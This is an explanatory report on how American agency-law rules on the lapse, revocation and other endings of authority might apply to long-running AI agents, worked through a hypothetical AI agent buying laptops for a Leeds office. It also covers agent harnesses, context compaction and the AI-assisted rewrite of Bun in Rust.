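# Lapse of authority through changed circumstances in long-running AI agent tasks

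## Authority, instructions and the passage of time

Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, as when a broker sells a client's shares or a manager orders stock for a shop. It has rules on how the agent's authority begins, how far it reaches and how it ends. Under § 3.09(2) of the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, authority can end without any message if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the person who gave the instruction would no longer agree to the action. This report calls that lapse.

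People now give similar errands to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools, such as a mailbox or an ordering account, to pursue a task over many steps. Some of these errands take days or weeks, and an instruction can go out of date in that time while the person who gave it can't be reached. Agency law has an answer to this problem for human agents, but it is less settled whether that answer helps with software, which may not legally count as an agent.

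### The legal terms

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in § 1.01 as a relationship to which both sides have agreed. The agent agrees to act for the principal, a person or organisation with the right to control the agent. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, gives the example of a stranger who reads a shop owner's advertisement for staff, walks in and starts serving customers. The stranger is not the owner's agent because the owner, despite wanting an agent, never agreed to this one.

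Assent is the principal's agreement that the agent take a given action. A manifestation is the words or conduct the principal uses to express that assent, or some other intention, to another person. Sending an e-mail or silently handing over the company card counts as a manifestation, but a wish the principal keeps private does not.

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action when the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it taken, and that belief is consistent with what the principal has manifested to the agent. The belief need not be correct. A manager who misreads an ambiguous e-mail still acts with actual authority if any sensible person might have misread it the same way.

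Under § 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, the authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", even if the instructions don't mention them. An agent who has to drive a parcel across the country for the principal may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

For a long task, the most important part of § 2.01 is its timing. The agent must hold the reasonable belief "at the time of taking action that has legal consequences for the principal". If an owner tells a manager on Monday to sell the firm's van and the manager sells it on Friday, a court would look at what the manager could reasonably believe on Friday. If the instruction covers two vans and the manager sells them a fortnight apart, the court would look at the manager's belief at each sale, and the manager might have actual authority for the first but not the second.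 Monday's message still counts for both sales, because the belief has to rest on what the principal conveyed, but the manager has to read it in light of what has happened since. Under § 2.02, a reasonable reading takes account of the context, including any circumstances of which the agent has notice.

Notice is broader than knowledge. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or are treated by the law as knowing it. The last of these often arises through an agent. On a page about a federal appeals decision, the American Law Institute quotes the court's statement that what an agent learns while acting within the scope of the agent's authority generally counts as known to the principal. "Reason to know" is harder to apply, because an agent who knows some of the facts may have reason to know the rest, and people can disagree about how much the known facts revealed.

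Apparent authority protects third parties, such as suppliers, who deal with an agent. Under § 2.03, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own manifestations. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes it from actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief. An agent without actual authority can therefore still bind the principal if it has apparent authority.

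A Nebraska case, *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, illustrates both tests. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother since 1998, always after discussing them with her. In November 2005 she entered a nursing home, and he signed the admission papers in the office while she stayed in her room. The papers included an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration, which meant giving up the right to sue in court. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home relied on that agreement. The trial court held that years of signing for her gave him actual authority. The appeal court reversed because her assent covered only the papers that the home required for admission, and the arbitration agreement was optional. It also found no apparent authority, since the mother had done nothing to suggest to the staff that her son could sign away her right to a trial.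 Seven years of practice showed that she trusted him to sign a certain kind of paper, but did not establish what she would have wanted when he was given a new kind.

### What weight a Restatement carries

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is a summary of law that judges have made case by case, not a statute. It comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts that has worked since 1923 to clarify and improve American law. In a guide to its publications, the American Law Institute (2025) says that Restatements are addressed mainly to courts. They set out the law as it now stands or as a court might properly state it, in the descriptive language of a judge rather than the commands of a legislature.

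Restatements lack the force of law on their own, but Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, points out that courts in every American jurisdiction cite them, close to 10,000 times in all by his count. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately to warn that modern Restatements are "of questionable value". Balganesh objects that the rules appear in bold, numbered text that looks like legislation, and that courts then interpret single words as if a legislature had voted on them, even though the text summarizes judicial opinions that each arose from a separate dispute.

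His warning applies to the reading of § 2.01 above. The phrase about the time of taking action is a drafter's summary of decided cases, and a court could state the point differently or find an exception. It is still the best short statement of the American position, and a lawyer arguing against it would need to justify doing so. It has no official standing outside the United States.

### How a long-running AI agent works

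A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by wrapping it in a program, usually called a harness, that connects it to tools. A task starts when the harness sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, for instance to search a mailbox for messages from a certain supplier. The harness carries out the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats, hundreds or thousands of times in a long task, until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it.

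The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it has only the text that the harness sends, which must fit in the context window. The window is the maximum the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observes that an AI agent running in a loop keeps generating material that might matter for the next step, so a person or a program has to choose what stays in the window. He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, adds that as the text grows, the model recalls its contents less accurately, even before the window is full.

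According to *Beyond Compaction*, a 2026 paper on the problem, if nobody intervenes, the session either stops when the context window fills or begins to drop the oldest content without warning. The instruction is normally the oldest content, so it is dropped first unless the harness keeps it.

The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier working history with a summary to free space for the AI agent to continue. The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's guidance, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, does this. As the limit approaches, the tool has the model summarize the message history. The summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out tool results that seem redundant. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most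 recently.

That is a sensible selection for programming, but the model is guessing, partway through the task, which facts will matter later. A remark about why somebody wanted the work done could easily look redundant beside a list of open bugs.

Two kinds of text, stored memory and instruction files, persist outside the context window. Stored memory consists of notes, such as a to-do list, that the AI agent writes to a file and reads back later. Instruction files hold standing directions, usually from the user or the developer. According to the documentation for Claude-Mem, a third-party tool for Claude Code, Claude Code loads files named CLAUDE.md when it starts work. Both kinds of text reliably carry information from one window to the next, including information that is no longer true. For example, a note that a supplier has 60 machines in stock will read the same a fortnight later, even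 if the machines have since been sold.

An AI agent can run intermittently, and it observes nothing between runs. Its operator can schedule it to start at eight every morning, for example, or whenever a message arrives. A scheduled run often begins with an empty context window, into which the harness loads the instruction, the instruction files and any notes from the previous run.

### How long the tasks last

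Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes developers increasingly asking AI agents to do work that spans hours or even days. One of the best-documented cases from 2026 lasted eleven days, from 3 to 14 May. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into Rust. Sumner created Bun and originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. The agents translated all 535,496 lines, with about 64 working at once at the peak. The work would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year.

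Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an Anthropic model before its release, so he is not a neutral judge of its quality. There is less reason to doubt the timing, because the code's change history is dated. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the result compile and pass its tests.

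Sumner divided the job into about 50 automated workflows, and for most of the period he read their output and corrected their directions. This supervision was needed. About two minutes into the main translation, the AI agents began to disrupt one another's unfinished work because several were running commands that shelve or discard changes in the same copy of the code. Each agent had started with an accurate picture of the files, but other agents then changed them.

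The purpose of the rewrite also changed, and no AI agent could have learned this from the code. On 5 May, in a comment that the blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* reproduces, Sumner told alarmed onlookers that he had not committed to the rewrite and would very probably throw all of it away. Nine days later he merged it into the main version of Bun. By his own account, he had moved within days from thinking the idea worth a try to intending to adopt it. The task was still to translate Bun into Rust, but the translation had gone from an experiment to the future of the product. This change made the work more welcome. It could as easily have made the work unwelcome, but Sumner was there to stop it if that had happened.

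An AI agent can also complete many tasks in a single session. In the *Beyond Compaction* experiment, one session completed 89 tasks in a row, over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with using a separate session for each task. This suggests that the context window need not be what ends a long job. However, tokens measure the amount of text rather than the time that has passed, and accuracy on a set task doesn't show that an agent would notice when nobody wants the task done any more.

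AI agents can take many more separate actions between one human message and the next than was possible before, although AI does not make the world change any faster. An employee on a three-week task can learn of changes through meetings and casual conversation, while an AI agent has only the text in its context window and whatever its tools return when it uses them.

### Forty laptops for Leeds

On 2 March the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to buy 40 laptops for the new Leeds office within three weeks, at up to £900 each. The agent therefore has until 23 March and may spend up to £36,000. It can read the firm's mail and place orders with suppliers. The owner then goes travelling and sends nothing further.

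In the legal vocabulary the owner is the principal, the message of 2 March is the manifestation, and the suppliers are third parties. The AI agent sits where a purchasing manager would sit. (An English court would apply English agency law to a real purchase for Leeds. The example serves to work through the American rule.)

The errand suits an AI agent well. It can ask for quotations on the first day, collect the replies as they arrive, compare models and delivery dates, and order in one or more batches. The work might take a few dozen short runs over the three weeks, with one or two compactions. The mailbox it searches for quotations also receives the firm's other correspondence.

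If the owner had asked a human manager instead, § 2.01 would apply anew to each order. On 3 March the manager could hardly doubt that the owner wants the laptops. On 20 March the same message is 18 days old, and what the manager can reasonably believe depends on what has happened since then and how much of it the manager has learned.

The owner asked for the laptops because the firm was opening an office in Leeds. What should the AI agent do if that reason disappears and nobody tells it?

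## The rule that changed circumstances can end authority

If the buyer were a human purchasing manager, § 3.09(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency would determine whether the manager still had authority. Under that section, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action. This applies even if the principal doesn't know about the change.

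Under § 8.09, an agent must act only within actual authority and must also comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A manager breaches the first duty by ordering laptops after the authority has lapsed, and the second by stopping while the instruction still binds. The exact wording therefore matters a good deal.

### What the wording requires

The rule requires a change in circumstances after the principal gives the authority. Suppose the manager learns on 10 March that the council condemned the Leeds building in January, before the owner's message. Only the manager's information has changed since that message, and "no longer" is an odd description of assent that rested on a mistake from the start. A court might treat the discovery itself as a change in circumstances, but it wouldn't need to. Section 2.01 requires the manager to believe that the owner wants the order to go ahead, and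 a manager who knows about the building can hardly believe that.

The agent must also have some means of knowing about the event. Suppose the landlord cancels the lease on 9 March, the manager orders laptops on the 10th and the landlord's letter arrives on the 11th. Read literally, the rule ends authority on the 9th, the day of the cancellation. But the manager could not draw a conclusion from a cancellation they had no chance to learn of, and their belief on the 10th was reasonable. USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, a commercial summary of American law, makes this explicit for one kind of event. If the property the agent was dealing with no longer exists, authority ceases when the agent has notice of that.

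The word "should" makes the test objective. A manager who opens the landlord's letter, thinks only about delivery dates and places the order has lost authority, just like one who understood the letter and ignored it. But the law also considers what the particular agent knows. Under § 2.02(2), which Open Casebook reproduces, any meaning that the agent knows the principal gives an instruction comes first. If the agent doesn't know of one, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the instruction. A manager who has been with the firm for ten years may know that the owner uses "Leeds" to mean the whole northern expansion, which a new manager would have no way of knowing.

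Under this test, the manager's authority ends if every sign suggests that the owner would call off the purchase, even if the owner would in fact still have wanted the laptops. But the agent needs more than suspicion to "conclude" this. A rumour that the landlord is short of money might justify a phone call to the owner, but it doesn't justify deciding that the owner no longer wants the laptops. The text doesn't specify exactly how sure the agent has to be.

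The manager should consider whether this particular owner would still assent to buying the laptops, rather than whether the purchase is wise. An agent carries out the principal's wishes and has no general commission to act in the principal's best interests. An owner who has often persisted with bad ideas may well assent to an unwise purchase.

The wording doesn't specify how much this imagined owner knows. The real owner is travelling, hasn't heard about the lease and, in the ordinary sense, still wants 40 laptops. USLegal adds the necessary condition, describing the principal as one who would not consent "if aware of such facts". Without that condition, the rule would never apply to principals who had missed the news, although they need it most.

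Finally, the text refers to the agent's "taking action", which most naturally means one action at a time. § 2.01 applies in the same way, and § 3.08, on loss of capacity, expressly refers to authority "to do the act". On this reading, a manager who may no longer order laptops may still read the firm's mail or tell a supplier that the firm needs a few more days.

### Whether the rule adds anything to § 2.01

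§ 3.09(2) gives the same result as § 2.01 in most cases, because § 2.01 already requires a reasonable belief at the moment of acting. A manager who should conclude that the owner would refuse can't also reasonably believe that the owner wants the purchase.

§ 2.01 and § 3.09(2) can give different results when the evidence is mixed. Under § 2.01, an agent has authority only if it can reasonably believe that the principal wants the action. Under § 3.09(2), authority ends when the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the signs were so evenly balanced that the manager couldn't reasonably reach either conclusion, the manager would have no authority to order under § 2.01 alone, but § 3.09(2) would not have ended the authority that the manager had before.

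American courts tend to presume that an agency continues. USLegal quotes a 1958 Kansas decision under which an agency, once shown to exist, "will be presumed to have continued" unless something shows its end or a great deal of time has passed. Anyone who claims that it ended has to prove it. This rule concerns evidence in court and doesn't directly settle what a manager should believe when deciding whether to act, but the same idea applies. The owner's message of 2 March remains good evidence of what the owner wants, and the manager can reasonably keep relying on it until there is contrary evidence of some weight.

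On that view, § 3.09(2) mostly applies § 2.01 to later events. But it also adds something, because the Restatement lists it with death and revocation among the ways authority ends. A change of circumstances can therefore take away an agent's right to continue, as well as give the agent a good excuse for stopping.

### Why silence can end authority

Changed circumstances can end an agent's authority because the principal remains in control. The principal can add to an instruction or change it at any point, so the agent must do what the principal wants when it acts, as far as it can reasonably tell. What the principal wanted when giving the instruction is usually the best evidence of this, but the principal's wishes may have changed since.

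Section 3.09(2) lets principals give brief instructions, in this case a single line. Without it, the owner would have had to write on 2 March that the manager should buy 40 laptops unless the lease fell through, the firm ran out of money, or the new staff all resigned, and then list every other mishap the owner could think of. The owner would also have had to watch for each of these while travelling and send an update if one happened.

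The law could instead have let authority last until somebody took it back. American law does recognise a power of that kind, but the Restatement separates it from agency and calls it a power given as security (§ 3.12). A lender, for example, might hold a power to sell a borrower's shares if the borrower fails to repay. Because the power protects the lender, it doesn't depend on whether the borrower still likes the arrangement. Under § 3.13 it ends when the borrower clears the debt, when its exercise becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender surrenders it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the borrower can't revoke it, and the borrower's death doesn't end it if the debt survives.

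Section 3.13 does not refer to what the borrower would now want. A purchasing manager has no stake comparable to the lender's. The manager's power to buy laptops exists for the firm's benefit, so continuing it once the firm would rather it stopped protects nobody.

The rule shifts the burden of keeping an instruction up to date from the principal, who knows why the instruction exists, to the agent, who may know much less. An agent told only to "buy 40 laptops" could miss a change that would be obvious to anyone who knew about Leeds.

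### The recognised triggers

The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, published in 1958, covered the common kinds of change in separate sections. The American Law Institute's catalogue entry for its work on the subject, *Agency*, describes that edition as completely superseded, and § 3.09(2) now covers these changes in one general sentence. Textbooks still teach the older list, which is useful as a source of examples as long as nobody treats an item on it as automatically settling a case.

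In the example of a change in value from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016), a principal wants an agent to buy silver and the price doubles overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that the authority has ended or is on hold. The strength of that inference depends on why the principal wanted the silver. A speculator who thought it was cheap no longer has that reason to buy, but a manufacturer with a contract to fill by Friday may have to pay the higher price.

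The Illinois Supreme Court faced a slower version of this problem in the 1870s. A Chicago property dealer claimed that a landowner had told him in June 1865 to sell two five-acre lots whenever he could get $150 an acre. The two men had no further contact. In February 1868 the dealer signed a contract to sell at that price. One witness valued the land at $300 an acre that spring, and another said it had already reached $500 in February, which would make the lots worth $5,000 when the contract price was $1,500. The buyer sued to enforce the contract and lost.

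The court's main reason was that the buyer hadn't proved that the dealer had any authority. It added that even if the owner had given the instruction, the dealer had a duty to tell him about the rise before trying to sell. This point is weaker as a precedent because the decision didn't depend on it. It also isn't a finding that the authority had ended, since a dealer who reported the rise might have received permission to sell. Still, the case shows how little protection a fixed price gives. The owner's $150 minimum made sense in 1865, but by 1868 a sale could meet it and still lose him most of the land's value.

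The same court had already considered an owner's price in *Bissell v. Terry* (1873). The owner had told a Chicago agent the lowest price he had in mind for some lots, but had also asked what they were really worth. According to the headnote, letters offered as authority to sell land are interpreted in light of the surrounding facts.

The rule is simpler when the subject matter is lost. An agent told to sell a painting loses that authority if the painting burns. Some statutes list this ending separately, and the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency* calls it the extinction of the agency's subject. USLegal notes an exception for things that the parties can replace without much harm to either. If a firm's delivery van is written off but the firm can hire an identical one the same afternoon, the driver still has authority to make the deliveries.

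A change in the law can end authority by making the task illegal. If a farmer sends an agent to buy a pesticide and the government bans it the next week, the agent should not buy it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong extends this trigger to laws that seriously interfere with the task but leave it legal. Applying that extension takes more judgement, because many principals would still want the task done if the new law only added some paperwork.

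Insolvency fits the rule less neatly, because bankruptcy can end an agent's authority without any inference about the principal's wishes. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* explains that bankruptcy ends an agency when it affects the subject matter, such as when the bankrupt principal's estate includes the land the agent was going to sell. According to USLegal, this happens whether or not the agent has notice, because the law has taken control of the property away from the principal. Being unable to pay one's debts, without a formal bankruptcy, doesn't end authority automatically, but it can be evidence under § 3.09(2). A purchasing manager who hears that the firm can't pay this month's salaries has reason to doubt that the owner still wants to spend £36,000 on laptops.

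The US Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Paine* that the outbreak of war does not, as was once thought, revoke every agency as a matter of law. Whether an agency continues depends on the circumstances and on the nature of the agency. *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance*, a section of an old legal treatise, quotes the case. In 1859, an army lieutenant named Ransom and his wife signed a power of attorney for the sale of their share of some vacant land in Washington. They wanted the money, and the taxes on the land were a burden. No sale went through until late 1864 or early 1865, more than three years into the Civil War, but the court found that the authority to sell had not lapsed.

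This result fits the present rule well. The war was a huge change, but it didn't make an empty plot or its tax bill more attractive to the couple who owned it. They still had their reason for selling, so the authority to sell continued. The treatise lists a Tennessee decision, *Conley v. Burson*, as contrary.

Disloyalty is an unusual change in circumstances because the agent causes it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the examples of an agent who embezzles from the principal or accepts an appointment adverse to the principal. A principal who knew would withdraw assent, and the agent can't claim not to know the facts. Under § 8.06, the principal may consent to some conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as dealing on behalf of the other side, but only after the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts.

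Authority can end through the passage of time alone. If the parties have set no period, the agency ends after a reasonable time, according to USLegal. It quotes a Connecticut judge, Kosicki (1969), who listed factors for deciding what is reasonable in *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n*, including the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation and "the likelihood of changes in the purposes of the principal". Formality helps explain why a signed power of attorney for the Washington land could last more than five years, while authority based on a remark to a stranger in a Chicago office looked doubtful after less than three.

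Time belongs on the list because the older an instruction is, the more likely it is that its purpose has changed, even if the agent can't say how. This matters less for the laptops, because the owner set a period of three weeks and few businesses change their purposes that fast.

Lists like this are never complete. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia complained in *Termination of Agencies* that the province's Powers of Attorney Act covered death, disability, bankruptcy and revocation but left out the passage of time, performance of the task, frustration and illegality. A general test such as § 3.09(2) avoids that problem, though it gives an agent less certainty about when its authority ends.

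*Kip v. Howes*, decided in New York in 1869, illustrates the general reasoning with a change that fits none of the usual headings. Morse & Co. had borrowed $30,000 through a broker, Anderson, and left securities with the lenders as a pledge. When Anderson went to repay the loan and collect the securities, the lenders refused the money. They said Morse & Co. also owed them on a separate stock deal, and they meant to keep the securities until it paid. Later they sent for Anderson and negotiated a settlement through him.

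In *Kip v. Howes*, Judge Jones held that Anderson's authority to collect the securities had by then ended as far as the lenders were concerned. Anderson had the power to repay a loan but not to settle a disputed debt, so continuing his authority would have been "wholly aimless and purposeless". The judge reasoned from ordinary experience that a principal doesn't keep an authority going once it has become useless in the circumstances.

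Jones asked what the lenders could assume, which is closer to the modern question of apparent authority. He also reasoned that nobody could presume that Morse & Co., the principal, had withdrawn authority until the news could reasonably have reached the firm. Since everyone worked in the lower part of the city, he allowed a day at most. Section 3.09(2) contains no such delay. The difference matters when an owner is travelling and out of touch, because under the 1869 reasoning the old authority might have lasted until the news reached them.

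### The cancelled lease

On 6 March the AI agent orders 15 of the 40 laptops at £860 each, for a total of £12,900. On 12 March it searches the mailbox for another supplier's quotation and opens an e-mail from the landlord of the Leeds building, who has sold the building and is cancelling the lease. The agent still has 25 laptops to buy, at a cost of up to £22,500.

We can assume for now that the rule applies to the AI agent exactly as it would to a manager. The cancellation happened after 2 March, and the AI agent has read about it. The owner's message tied the laptops to the new Leeds office, so anyone who has both messages can see the connection. The remaining question is whether the owner would still assent to another order if they knew about the lease.

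The owner might well still want the laptops. The firm could use them anywhere, unlike carpets cut to fit a particular floor. It may have already hired the Leeds staff, and it may find another building within a month. If the landlord's e-mail had offered the floor above on the same terms, the cancellation would hardly matter.

But the rule concerns whether the owner would assent to placing an order on 12 March. An owner who had just heard that the office was gone would want to think before spending another £22,500 on equipping it, even if the firm later turned out to need every machine. Eleven days of the three weeks remain, so a short wait would do little harm. The AI agent should therefore conclude that the owner would no longer assent to an immediate order, and that its authority to place one has lapsed. The order for the 15 laptops was still authorised, because the lease was in place on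 6 March as far as anyone could tell from the mailbox, and a later e-mail can't make that order unauthorised in hindsight.

### Whether the authority can come back

Two days later the landlord writes again. The sale of the building has collapsed and the lease stands after all. Can the AI agent go back to ordering?

Under the older approach, the authority could probably revive. Both Open Textbooks for Hong Kong and USLegal state that a change in value or business conditions may terminate *or suspend* authority, and a suspension can end when its cause does. § 3.09(2) uses only the word "terminates" and makes no provision for revival. Read strictly, it means the authority ended on 12 March and the AI agent needs new authority. Under § 3.01, only a manifestation by the principal can create it, so the landlord, who is not the principal, cannot.

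In *Kip v. Howes* the court accepted that a principal could renew an authority that circumstances had ended, but it required a clear act. One of the lenders had met Morse in the street and mentioned that Anderson had called several times about the loan and that they wanted it closed. Morse answered that he would see to it. Jones decided that this didn't count as a renewal, noting that Morse had said he would see to "it", not that he would see Anderson, which suggested that he meant to handle the matter himself.

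Suspension suits the purpose of the rule better. If an agent should follow the principal's present wishes, and the only reason to doubt them has gone, it would be strange for the agent to wait until the owner repeats the message of 2 March. § 2.01 also supports suspension, since by 14 March the agent can again reasonably believe that the owner wants the laptops. The strict reading has one practical advantage. A landlord who has cancelled and reinstated a lease within two days may change course again, and new confirmation from the owner would settle whether the firm still trusts the arrangement.

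### A fall in laptop prices

Suppose instead that the lease is unchanged and the only change is a 5% fall in laptop prices on 12 March. A laptop that cost £880 the day before now costs £836, which saves £1,100 on the remaining 25.

Like the silver case, this is a change in value, but here the agent clearly still has authority to buy. The owner wanted laptops for an office, the office still needs them and they have become slightly cheaper. Section 3.09(2) requires a conclusion, and with a deadline of 23 March and a few pounds at stake on each machine, it is only speculation that the owner might prefer to wait for a further fall, a preference the owner has never expressed.

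The fall in price does affect what the AI agent may reasonably pay. If one supplier still charges £880 and another sells the identical machine, with the same delivery date, for £836, both prices are within the £900 limit, but it's hard to believe that the owner wants the more expensive one. If prices halved, the owner would still want the laptops, but the limit would allow the AI agent to pay about twice the market rate, and it would be as poor a guide as the $150 an acre was in 1868.

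A 5% rise would work differently, because it would take the £880 model to £924, above the £900 limit the owner set on 2 March. The AI agent couldn't buy it because of that limit, not because the owner's wishes had changed.

The reason for a price change can matter more than its size. If the price had dropped by only 5%, or £44, because the manufacturer had started recalling the model for faulty batteries, the AI agent would have good reason to think the owner no longer wanted that model.

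## How lapse differs from revocation and other endings

In the laptop story, the owner has sent nothing since 2 March, and a landlord's e-mail ended the authority to order. Authority can also end because one side says it is over, an agreed date arrives or somebody dies. In practice, these endings differ mainly in who has to know about them.

In § 3.06, the American Law Institute lists the ways authority can end, including any that a statute adds. It gives the details in the sections that follow.

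| Ending | Trigger | Who must do what | When it takes effect | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse, § 3.09(2) | Circumstances in which the principal would no longer assent | The principal does nothing; the agent must draw the conclusion | When circumstances arise from which the agent should draw it | The agent's, perhaps including what it should have found out |
| Revocation, § 3.10 | The principal withdraws authority | The principal tells the agent, by words or conduct | When the agent has notice | The agent's |
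| Renunciation, § 3.10 | The agent gives up the job | The agent tells the principal | When the principal has notice | The principal's |
| Agreed expiry or completion, § 3.09(1) | The agreed date or event arrives, or the agent finishes | Nobody; both sides agreed beforehand | As agreed | Nobody's, unless they agreed otherwise |
| Agent's death, § 3.07(1) | The agent dies | Nobody | At once | Nobody's |
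| Principal's death, § 3.07(2) | The principal dies | Nobody | When the agent has notice | The agent's |
| Principal's incapacity, § 3.08(1) | The principal loses the legal capacity to do the act | Nobody | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it | The agent's |

A principal revokes authority by a manifestation to the agent, so a message to somebody else isn't a revocation. Suppose the owner e-mails the firm's accountant that the Leeds plan is off, and the AI agent finds the e-mail while looking for an invoice. The owner has revoked nothing under § 3.10, but the AI agent's authority still lapses because the agent has read, in the owner's own words, that the reason for the laptops is gone.

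The principal can revoke authority even after promising not to. An owner who has promised a manager full discretion over buying until 23 March can still withdraw that authority on 9 March. The owner may have to compensate the manager for breach of contract, but the manager can no longer buy on the owner's behalf. In renunciation, the agent ends the authority instead. A manager's resignation, for example, takes effect when the owner has notice of it.

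An agreed ending takes effect without anyone sending a notice. Once the AI agent has ordered 40 laptops, it has no authority to buy a forty-first, even at half price. The deadline, "within three weeks", is less clear. It might mean that the authority ends on 23 March, or only that the owner wants the job done by then but would still want the last five laptops a day late. Under Section 3.09(1), authority ends "as agreed", so the answer depends on what the two sides meant.

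If the owner dies in an accident, a manager who orders laptops the next morning, before news of the death reaches the office, still has authority. If the buyer were a company, the company would be the principal, so the owner's death wouldn't be the principal's death. But under § 3.07(4), unless other law provides otherwise, a company's agent loses authority once the company starts a process that will end its existence, and that rule doesn't mention notice.

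Illness alone doesn't end authority. A manager who hears that the owner is unconscious in hospital but should recover within days may keep buying. The owner can also sign a document in advance that keeps the authority in force even if the owner permanently loses capacity.

Some American states apply the notice requirement to nearly every ending. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), revocation and the principal's death or incapacity end an agency "as to every person having notice". The Montana Legislature uses the same words for expiry, renunciation, the loss of the agency's subject and the agent's death or incapacity. An agency can therefore end for a manager who has read the owner's message but continue for a supplier who hasn't heard. The Restatement reaches a similar result with separate rules for the agent's actual authority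 and for what third parties may believe.

Neither Montana section mentions changed circumstances. The closest ground is extinction of the subject, but the laptops still exist after the lease is cancelled. A Montana court could still find a lapse by reasoning from earlier decisions, but the sections contain no wording it could apply directly.

### A change of mind that nobody hears about

On 9 March the owner decides that the firm isn't ready for Leeds after all, but tells nobody. The lease is still in force, and the mailbox contains no sign of the decision. On 10 March the AI agent orders the remaining 25 laptops.

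If we treat the AI agent as we would a manager, it had full authority to do so. The owner said and did nothing to revoke that authority, so § 3.10 doesn't apply. Nothing happened that could lead an agent to conclude that the owner had changed their mind, so § 3.09(2) doesn't apply either. Under § 2.01, the belief that the owner wanted laptops was as reasonable on 10 March as on 3 March.

The agent's order was still authorized even though the owner no longer wanted the laptops, because the owner could have prevented it with one line of text, while the agent had no way to discover the owner's decision. The opposite rule would also invite abuse. If laptop prices collapsed on 11 March, an owner could claim to have privately decided against the purchase on the 9th, and that claim would be very hard to disprove.

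### A stop message that does not arrive

Now suppose the owner does write to the AI agent on 9 March, telling it to stop buying, but the phone loses its connection and the message stays in the outbox until the 11th. The agent's order of 10 March is still authorised, because a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The owner bears the risk of failed delivery, which seems fair because only the owner knows the message exists.

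The case is harder if the message reaches the firm's mailbox on 9 March and the AI agent, which runs once a day, places an order the next morning without opening it. A manager shouldn't be able to escape a revocation by leaving the post unopened, and the law can treat people as knowing what has arrived where they normally receive instructions. The same should hold for software, or an AI agent that ran once a week could still place orders days after the owner's message had arrived. On that view, the revocation takes effect when the message arrives in the mailbox, even if the agent hasn't seen it yet.

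### News that the agent did not read

In this version the owner sends nothing. The landlord's e-mail about the cancelled lease arrives on the morning of 12 March. The AI agent searches the mailbox for one supplier's name, finds the quotation it needs, and orders 25 laptops that afternoon without ever opening the landlord's e-mail.

It did not know about the cancellation, but under § 3.09(2) a court could include facts that a careful agent would have found. What a careful agent would have found depends largely on its job. A manager who handles the firm's post every day, and is about to spend more than £20,000 on equipping an office, would have little excuse for missing a letter from that office's landlord. That manager's authority ended in the morning, and the manager spent the afternoon buying without knowing that. A manager whom the owner had given access to a mailbox of 4,000 messages only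 to collect quotations would have a much better excuse.

Missing the news that its authority has ended is an ordinary risk for an agent in cases of lapse, because the news can appear in many places that nobody chose for giving instructions. A revocation carries this risk only if it arrives and nobody opens it. A silent change of mind doesn't carry it, because there is no message to miss.

### What the supplier can still claim

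The supplier who took the order on 12 March has heard nothing about the lease. Under § 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. If the owner opened the trade account and connected the AI agent to it, and the firm has already paid for the 15 laptops ordered on 6 March, the supplier could probably hold the firm to the second order. The firm would then owe £21,500, at £860 each, for laptops with no office to go to. The supplier's claim would be weaker if its own driver had tried to deliver the first 15 to Leeds on 11 March and found the building shut.

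The same applies after a revocation, so an owner who wants to be safe has to tell both the agent and every supplier that has been dealing with it.

A firm can be liable to the supplier even if it never represented the agent as authorised. Section 2.05 applies where a supplier reasonably believes that an order is the firm's and acts on that belief to its detriment. The firm is liable if it carelessly caused the belief, or if it had notice of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. An owner who sees the order confirmation on 14 March and does nothing for a week while the supplier sets up 25 machines would have a weak defence.

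A human manager who ordered after the lapse could face a claim from the firm or the supplier. Ordering without actual authority breaches § 8.09, so the firm can try to recover its loss, which is roughly the price minus the laptops' resale value. If the supplier can't hold the firm to the order, it may bring a claim against the manager instead, because the common law generally treats someone who makes a contract in another's name as promising that they have the power to do so.

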